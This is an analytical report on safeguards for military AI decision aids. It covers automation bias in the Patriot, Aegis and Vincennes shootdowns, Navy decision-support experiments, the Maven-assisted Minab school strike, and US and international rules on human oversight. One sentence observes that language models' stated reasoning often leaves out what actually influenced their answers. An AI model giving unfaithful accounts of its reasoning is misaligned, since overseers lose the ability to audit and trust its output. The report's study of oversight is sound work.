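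The safeguard also fails when crews skip it under pressure. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual in which the Navy warned Aegis crews that their IFF equipment might be "functioning improperly". If an aircraft did not reply, the crew should direct as many friendly aircraft as possible to the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, they had to assume the aircraft was an enemy. The second instruction overrides the first when time is short, which is when a mistake is most likely. The crew of the USS Gettysburg mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy in 2024.

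### Patriot after 2003

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), the Army psychologist John Hawley writes that the Army replaced the standby arrangement that had contributed to the loss of an F/A-18 in 2003. The new setting, called Weapon Safe, prevents the software from engaging a track until an operator consents.

Weapon Safe would probably have saved the F/A-18, because readying the launchers would no longer have been enough to fire an interceptor. It might not have saved the British Tornado, because a crew that believes a missile is coming will usually consent to firing. Hawley gives no error rates from before and after the change. The extra step also takes time, which could matter in a heavy missile attack.

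Restoring communications addresses a different weakness, the isolation of the battery that shot down the Tornado. After the war, Hawley's team helped revise and test the procedures that connect a battery with the people and equipment outside it that influence a decision to fire. A working link gives a crew someone to ask and makes a rule against firing without permission more practical. But it helps only if the people at the other end know more than the crew. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the link worked, and battalion headquarters gave the mistaken order.

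Hawley thinks training matters more than either change. The Army's inquiry had called Patriot too lethal for crews with so little training. His team and the Air Defense School built a trial course for soldiers from a working Patriot unit. Expert operators taught the course, which used repeated practice meant to build judgment. Hawley says the course worked well and the soldiers liked it, but he helped design it and gives no scores.

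The Army then let units buy the training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method. The Pentagon's testing chief, J. Michael Gilmore, later reported that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Research cited by Hawley suggests that operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, and the Army often moves them to another post before then. Although this safeguard requires long preparation, it takes little time in combat.

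### Two services, similar machines

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both identify tracks and fire automatically, but the services have used them differently. In their report for the research centre CSET, Kahn and colleagues describe Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even in an automatic mode. Navy training also stresses that equipment fails and that the sailors are responsible for the result.

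The comparison shows that an organisation's rules can change how people use nearly the same technology. It does not show that the Navy's approach is safer, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither service's approach is fail-safe. The missiles from the Vincennes alone killed almost 100 times as many people as the two Patriot shootdowns, but death tolls are a poor measure of safety because an airliner carries far more people than a fighter. A fair comparison would require data on how many friendly and civilian aircraft each service's crews tracked, how much time they had, and how many wrong labels they corrected.

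Adding people to the identification process helps if they check different things. Aboard the Vincennes, several sailors repeated the F-14 label to one another, and the repetition probably made it more convincing.

### What the Navy tried after the Vincennes

The Navy responded to the shootdown with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its first tests showed that the Vincennes crew's mistakes were not unusual. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced officers in simulators mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later.

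The researchers designed a display to make such errors less likely. They wanted it to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers, so they concentrated on presenting data the ship already had:

- A side view plotted a track's altitude and distance over time, so that officers did not have to remember earlier readings.
- An arrow showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.
- A panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with missing information and assumptions. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might mean assuming that it carried a weapon, which a friendly pilot could go and check.

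Eight expert teams tested a slightly earlier version of the display. Each team played four crowded and ambiguous scenarios, two with the display and two without it. With the display, the teams identified significantly more of the important contacts at the early and middle stages, though not at the end. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking one another for basic data.

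These gains are useful, but Morrison and colleagues did not report whether the teams made fewer mistaken attacks. Faster defensive action, which helps against a real fighter, is disastrous against an airliner. The officers also spent more time on the quick summaries than on the panel of evidence for and against, although they rated that panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft.

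The programme's last experiment, reported in *Application of Cognitive Load Theory* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002), combined the display with training. The participants were 96 Navy officers in 16 teams of six. Half the teams took a two-and-a-half-hour computer course on decision-making, then learned to exchange information better and to review their own performance. In each of these teams, only the two senior members had the new display. The trained teams were significantly better at exchanging information, communicating clearly and showing leadership. They also seemed to support one another more, but that difference could have been due to chance.

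The researchers then combined performance and effort into one score:

efficiency = (*P* − *W*) / √2

*P* is the team's performance and *W* is the workload a member reported, both measured in standard deviations from the average. A positive score means a team performed well for the effort its members felt they were making.

| Average efficiency score | With training and display | Without |
|---|---|---|
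| Captain and tactical action officer | 0.20 | −0.32 |
| Other four members | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Decisions made on time | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Correct decisions made late | 0.14 | −0.18 |

The two officers with the display benefited most clearly. Everyone in a team had the same performance score, so the difference between these officers and their teammates must come from workload. The display seems to have made a demanding job feel easier.

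The last two rows suggest that trained teams took longer and decided better. Taking longer may make a decision useless against a missile, but it might also keep a team from shooting down an airliner. But the statistical evidence for this pattern is weak, and Johnston and colleagues do not give the delay in seconds. They could not randomly assign officers to the two conditions, and the same teams got both the training and the display, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

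### Making people think before they agree

Another approach is to require an officer to judge a target before seeing the software's answer. The evidence for it is indirect. People in the aircraft surveys, who answered before seeing the advice, followed wrong advice less often than Skitka's students, but they also had an easier task.

To estimate what this method could achieve, suppose an officer and a program each label the same 1,000 aircraft as friendly or hostile. The program mislabels about 5% of them and the officer about 10%, and their errors are independent.

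| Result | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| Both right | 855 |
| Program wrong, officer right | 45 |
| Program right, officer wrong | 95 |
| Both wrong | 5 |

The officer and the program disagree about 140 aircraft, which the officer can examine again. Only five errors go unnoticed, compared with 50 if the officer simply accepts the program's labels. At two minutes each, however, the first judgments alone would take 33 hours. The method also loses most of its value if the officer and the program rely on the same blurred image, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

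A prompt to check the advice takes less time but is easy to ignore. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent warnings for drivers who relied too much on its steering software, and to suspend the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues note that four months later the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation that covered this fix. Too many warnings at once can also obscure the problem. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, the number of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to recognise that the aircraft had stalled.

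Prompts probably work better when they require people to do something. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants and concluded that putting more effort into verifying advice makes people less likely to accept an AI's mistakes. A targeting program could, for instance, require an analyst to open the newest photograph of a building and enter its date before the building moves to the next stage. If that took three minutes, checking 1,000 buildings would take 50 hours, or two and a half hours for each of 20 people. This delay is modest for planned strikes on fixed targets but too long for a missile crew.

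There is less evidence that showing uncertainty helps. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* argues that commanders would make sounder decisions if their maps showed how uncertain the software's identifications were, and proposes a way to test this in simulated battles. But the displayed uncertainty may itself be wrong, since image classifiers are often overconfident.

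Explanations of a system's advice have had the most disappointing results. They often fail to improve decisions, and according to Romeo and Conti, they can increase misplaced trust when they are too technical, too demanding or too simple, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. Most of this research comes from fields such as healthcare.

Explanations made participants in the Israeli targeting experiments more likely to accept recommendations, but this is not always an improvement. If officers accept more recommendations without getting better at telling good ones from bad, they will also accept more wrong ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile for supply orders but not for air strikes.

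### Approval and objection

Human approval alone has a poor record. The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg both decided to fire, and the Pentagon says that human commanders decide on every strike that Maven helps to prepare. Officers did reject the false nuclear warnings, because they had other information and enough time to use it. The people who reviewed the Minab target apparently worked from outdated information.

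The pace of a campaign weakens human approval further. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that strikes on Iran had hit 13,000 targets after a month. If one target record in 100 had been wrong, the people approving the strikes would have needed to find 130 errors. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that forces use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. An officer who refuses a target therefore slows work that superiors want done.

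One remedy is to give some people the job of objecting. The Pentagon adopted a plan of this kind in 2022. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the plan as calling for up-to-date maps of where civilians were and closer study of the risks before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. They may be right, but there is no measured result because the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, before the military had fully carried it out.

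Specialists who challenge targets need current information and enough authority to delay a strike, because otherwise commanders can bypass their warnings. According to Albergotti, target vetting could provide a more thorough check if commanders request it, because analysts examine images in fine detail for changes.

### Software that checks the software

After the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's September 2026 reporting, says the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. No published figures show how many errors these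 changes have caught.

The value of a second check depends largely on where it gets its information. Suppose 10 of 1,000 target records are wrong because buildings have changed use. Even a sophisticated program may find none of the errors if it rereads the same records and photographs. A program that compares the records with a public map might find seven, if the map shows the current use of those seven buildings. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have proposed such a comparison with services like Google Maps, with people reviewing anything that looks odd.

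The comparison would also flag some correct records. If it flagged 5% of the 990 correct records, analysts would have about 57 cases to examine, including the seven real errors. At 20 minutes each, that is 19 hours of work, or less than an hour each for 20 people. Public maps can also be out of date, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school.

A second check can sometimes catch a fault without new data. For example, an alert for old records needs only a date. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* states that targeting platforms like Maven already have functions that planners can configure to flag old data and request more verification. It isn't publicly known whether anyone had switched on such a function before the strike. Even a working alert could miss a bad record like Minab's if each routine review updated the record's date.

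Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, according to The Yeshiva World. If an analyst uses Maven to discover that a barracks has become a clinic, someone still has to change the original record. Otherwise the correction may stall, as the 2019 note about the Minab school did.

When software changes frequently, its users also need training. Boeing added new flight-control software to its 737 Max without explaining it well to pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people. Unless Central Command's staff learn exactly what the new version of Maven checks, they may again treat the lack of a flag as clearance.

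### Which safeguards deserve priority

Time and money should go first to an independent source of information, because there is direct evidence that it exposes false warnings. Training and better displays help people use that source, and a consent step gives them a chance to stop a launch. The table lists the safeguards roughly in order of the evidence for them, strongest first.

| Safeguard | Where tried | What happened | Strength of evidence | How it fails |
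|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent confirmation | US missile warning, 1979–1980 | Officers exposed false attacks within minutes | Strong: detailed records of several alarms | Shared faults, or too little time |
| Displays of trends and evidence | Navy simulators, 1990s | Teams recognised important contacts earlier | Moderate: small experiment, no count of mistaken attacks | Crews may act faster on a wrong belief |
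| Team training with new displays | Navy simulators | Better teamwork, and apparently better but slower decisions | Moderate to weak: no random assignment | Decisions may come too late |
| Required effort to verify | Experiments, mostly civilian | People accepted fewer AI mistakes | Moderate: little military testing | People rush, or have nothing new to check |
| Expert training | Trial with a Patriot unit | Reportedly good results, but the Army did not follow through | Weak: no published scores | Soldiers change posts too soon |
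| Consent before launch | Patriot after 2003 | Removed one cause of accidental launches | Weak: no error rates | The operator believes the false alert |
| Better communications | Patriot after 2003 | Teams revised and tested procedures | Weak: no separate results | Headquarters shares or adds to the mistake |
| More people identifying tracks | Navy Aegis ships | Serious errors still occurred | Weak: no fair comparison with the Army | People repeat the same wrong label |
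| Judging before seeing advice | Aircraft-identification surveys | Few cadets followed wrong advice | Weak: no comparison with advice shown first | The officer and software share an error |
| Staff who challenge targets | Pentagon, 2022–2025 | The government ended the programme early | Weak: officials' opinions | Old data, or commanders who overrule them |
| Software that re-checks intelligence | Maven after Minab | Dozens of changes | Weak: no published results | It draws on the same bad records |
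| Displayed uncertainty | Proposed for simulated battles | No measured reduction in errors | Very weak | The displayed figure is wrong |
| Explanations | Civilian experiments and Israeli targeting tests | More acceptance, often without better accuracy | Moderate evidence that they are insufficient | Misplaced trust increases |
| Human approval alone | Most of the systems described here | People approved several disastrous attacks | Strong evidence that it is insufficient | The approver sees only the software's version |

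## Do current rules cover tools that only give advice?

Most rules on military AI concern weapons that can attack without human intervention, so a program that proposes a target and waits for approval usually falls outside them. The older law protecting civilians binds a commander who acts on such a proposal, but it contains nothing specific about software. Armed forces can drop any safeguard that no rule requires.

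### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapon systems and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has chosen.

Designers of both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The military must test the systems realistically and have lawyers review them. Displays must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks are exempt from this approval.

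The directive covers advice from software that is part of a weapon system. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that identifies potential targets, points them out to operators or ranks them, so Patriot and Aegis fall under it even when a person decides to fire. But the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and Maven does not fire anything. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the directive does not extend to tools that analyse intelligence, propose targets or rank plans. In their view, these tools have escaped scrutiny because people wrongly assume that software which only informs a decision leaves human judgment intact.

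CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system. If the Pentagon classed Maven as semi-autonomous, Maven would need realistic testing, a legal review, trained operators, and data sources that the relevant staff can understand and audit, but it would not need the three officials' approval. The data requirement might have helped at Minab, because a screen that clearly showed the age of the school's record could have prompted someone to look at a newer picture.

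Systems covered by the directive can still be involved in accidents. The rule about displays addresses the confusion over firing modes that led to the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, but the directive was first issued in 2012. The USS Gettysburg fired on American jets almost two years after the current version took effect. The directive requires "transparent feedback on system status", yet the sailors on duty did not know that their IFF was failing.

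Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to AI decision aids. Under their proposal, one person would be accountable for each engagement, operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and the software would keep a readable record of its reasoning. The review rule might have missed the Minab school, which was apparently on the target list because of an old entry made by a person, not an AI suggestion. The record would also be less useful than it sounds, because the reasoning language models give often leaves out what influenced their answers.

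### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest revision to January 2023. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

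Unlike the directive, the memorandum applies to all AI that the national security agencies use, including decision aids. It requires this AI to be reliable and controllable, and orders common testing methods and a training curriculum within 120 days. Better training could help people who use Maven, but the memorandum doesn't set a minimum standard for checking a target before a strike. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that the memorandum leaves accountability with the chain of command, not with outside regulators.

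Suppliers have lost influence too. In January, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring them to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Under that policy, their contracts could no longer forbid uses that the law allows.

The Pentagon has also reportedly revised its targeting doctrine. According to *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary of Western reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, people still initiate actions under current rules, but the new doctrine allows for a later move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control.

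### The duty to verify a target

Under the law of armed conflict, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. Article 57 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties. The United States has not joined that treaty, but Just Security treats the duties as customary law, which binds the country anyway. If there is doubt about whether an army is using a school for military purposes, attackers must presume that it is not.

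What is feasible depends on the time, information and resources available. A Patriot crew with a minute to act cannot investigate much, whereas the planners at Minab had a fixed target and could get recent satellite images. According to Just Security, their use of years-old data is hard to reconcile with a duty to do everything feasible. On the Vincennes, rechecking the altitude would have taken seconds, so the duty probably required it, although lawyers could argue about how much checking is feasible during a gun battle.

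No rule forbids a commander to rely on software, but the commander remains responsible for verification and needs reasonable grounds to trust the output. A label with no date or source is weak grounds if there is time to look further. Under US targeting doctrine, officers should already check that target data are current and not simply accept a database label. A military lawyer's review adds little if the lawyer sees only the outdated record. Just Security notes that the United States reportedly relied on an outdated map when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, long before Maven.

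If officers had followed these rules at Minab, they would probably have found the school. The rules would not have protected the crews of the Tornado or the F/A-18s, because the duty to verify is meant to protect civilians, not an army's own aircraft.

Punishing someone for Minab would be harder than showing that the strike broke the law. Under the treaty of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough. Human Rights Watch uses a broader standard that includes recklessness. According to Just Security, dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law, is a more realistic charge because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

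Just Security considered commanders unlikely to be liable under international criminal law unless someone had specifically warned them that the school was misclassified. The warnings that CNN later reported, in July, were about Iranian targets in general. They make recklessness or dereliction easier to argue, but they do not show that any commander knew the building was a school.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that when nobody acts wilfully in an accident, nobody is criminally liable and victims have no guarantee of compensation. She proposes new ways to compensate victims, partly to give armed forces a reason to learn from mistakes. A decision aid may widen this legal gap, because everyone involved can claim to have relied on a label that someone else entered.

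### International agreements

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, is one of the few international texts that clearly cover advisory tools. It applies to military AI in general, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. They have committed to training the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Such training could have taught Central Command's staff not to assume that Maven would flag old intelligence. But the declaration is not legally binding, and the United States had endorsed it more than two years before Minab.

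Other general standards have the same weakness. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes NATO's principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and Britain's standard of "appropriate human oversight". An officer could not tell from either phrase whether 20 seconds is long enough to check a target.

The UN talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons, which the 2025 draft text describes as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. A tool whose user approves every strike therefore falls outside the definition. Among the accidents described here, the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 fits the definition best, because the batteries were in automatic mode.

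At the talks' review conference in November 2026, the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled. The head of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots objected that armed forces were already using such technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". They were, but a treaty based on the 2025 definition would not have affected the Minab strike.

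### Promises about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US law passed the next month makes it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

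The American and Chinese promise is useful because it rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself. It would not have changed any of the false alarms described here, because people were already making the decisions. A president who ordered a launch because an AI had wrongly reported an attack would still be keeping the promise. Neither the promise nor the US law requires independent confirmation, the safeguard that worked in 1979 and 1980. A rule requiring it could also forbid using a single computer for both the warning and its confirmation.

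An American framework that accompanied Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security went further. It barred agencies from removing people from actions critical to *informing* a president's nuclear decision, as well as executing it. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably included this framework. The new memorandum also called for a classified annex, which may contain a replacement.

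The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not include a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

### Proposals after Minab

That ban is part of the committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The draft also includes rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, and a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Whether the rules would cover Maven depends on how the final bill defines the systems. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check those systems, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

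ARI, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. That is probably too short to matter. It gives a person time to press a button but not to consult a second source, and even the 20-second checks that Lavender's users reported could achieve little.

| Proposal | Would it have changed a case? |
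|---|---|
| Keep records of target data and selection logic (Senate committee) | It would help investigators of the Minab strike, but probably would not have prevented it |
| Collect reports of failures and near misses (Senate committee) | Possibly the Gettysburg, if the crew had received reports of IFF faults on other ships |
| Let operators intervene and take manual control (Senate committee) | Not the Vincennes or the Gettysburg, whose captains already had control |
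| Require five seconds for a decision (ARI) | Probably none |
| Make suppliers list known failure modes before a contract (ARI) | Possibly Minab, if the list had warned that Maven might not flag old intelligence |
| Make one person accountable for each engagement (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) | Possibly Minab, if that person had asked for a recent image |

None of these proposals would directly require a new photograph before a strike on a fixed building, which is the check most likely to have saved the school.

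### The case against more restrictions

The administration argues in the June memorandum that "undue bureaucracy" slowed the military's adoption of AI while rivals deployed AI with little regard for human oversight. It adds that AI can protect American troops and make strikes more precise, which would also spare civilians. If so, people could die because a good tool was delayed. But the memorandum gives no example of a tool that arrived too late.

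Rules can also delay repairs. The changes to Maven after Minab would have taken longer if three senior officials had had to approve each one. That delay is a good reason not to require such approval for every update, but it hardly counts against requiring a recent photograph of a fixed target.

Careful checks may even make a force more effective. Crootof cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. In special operations, the mission success rate rose as the rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could explain both trends, so these findings do not prove that extra checks improved the missions. They are still evidence against assuming that protecting civilians makes a force less successful.
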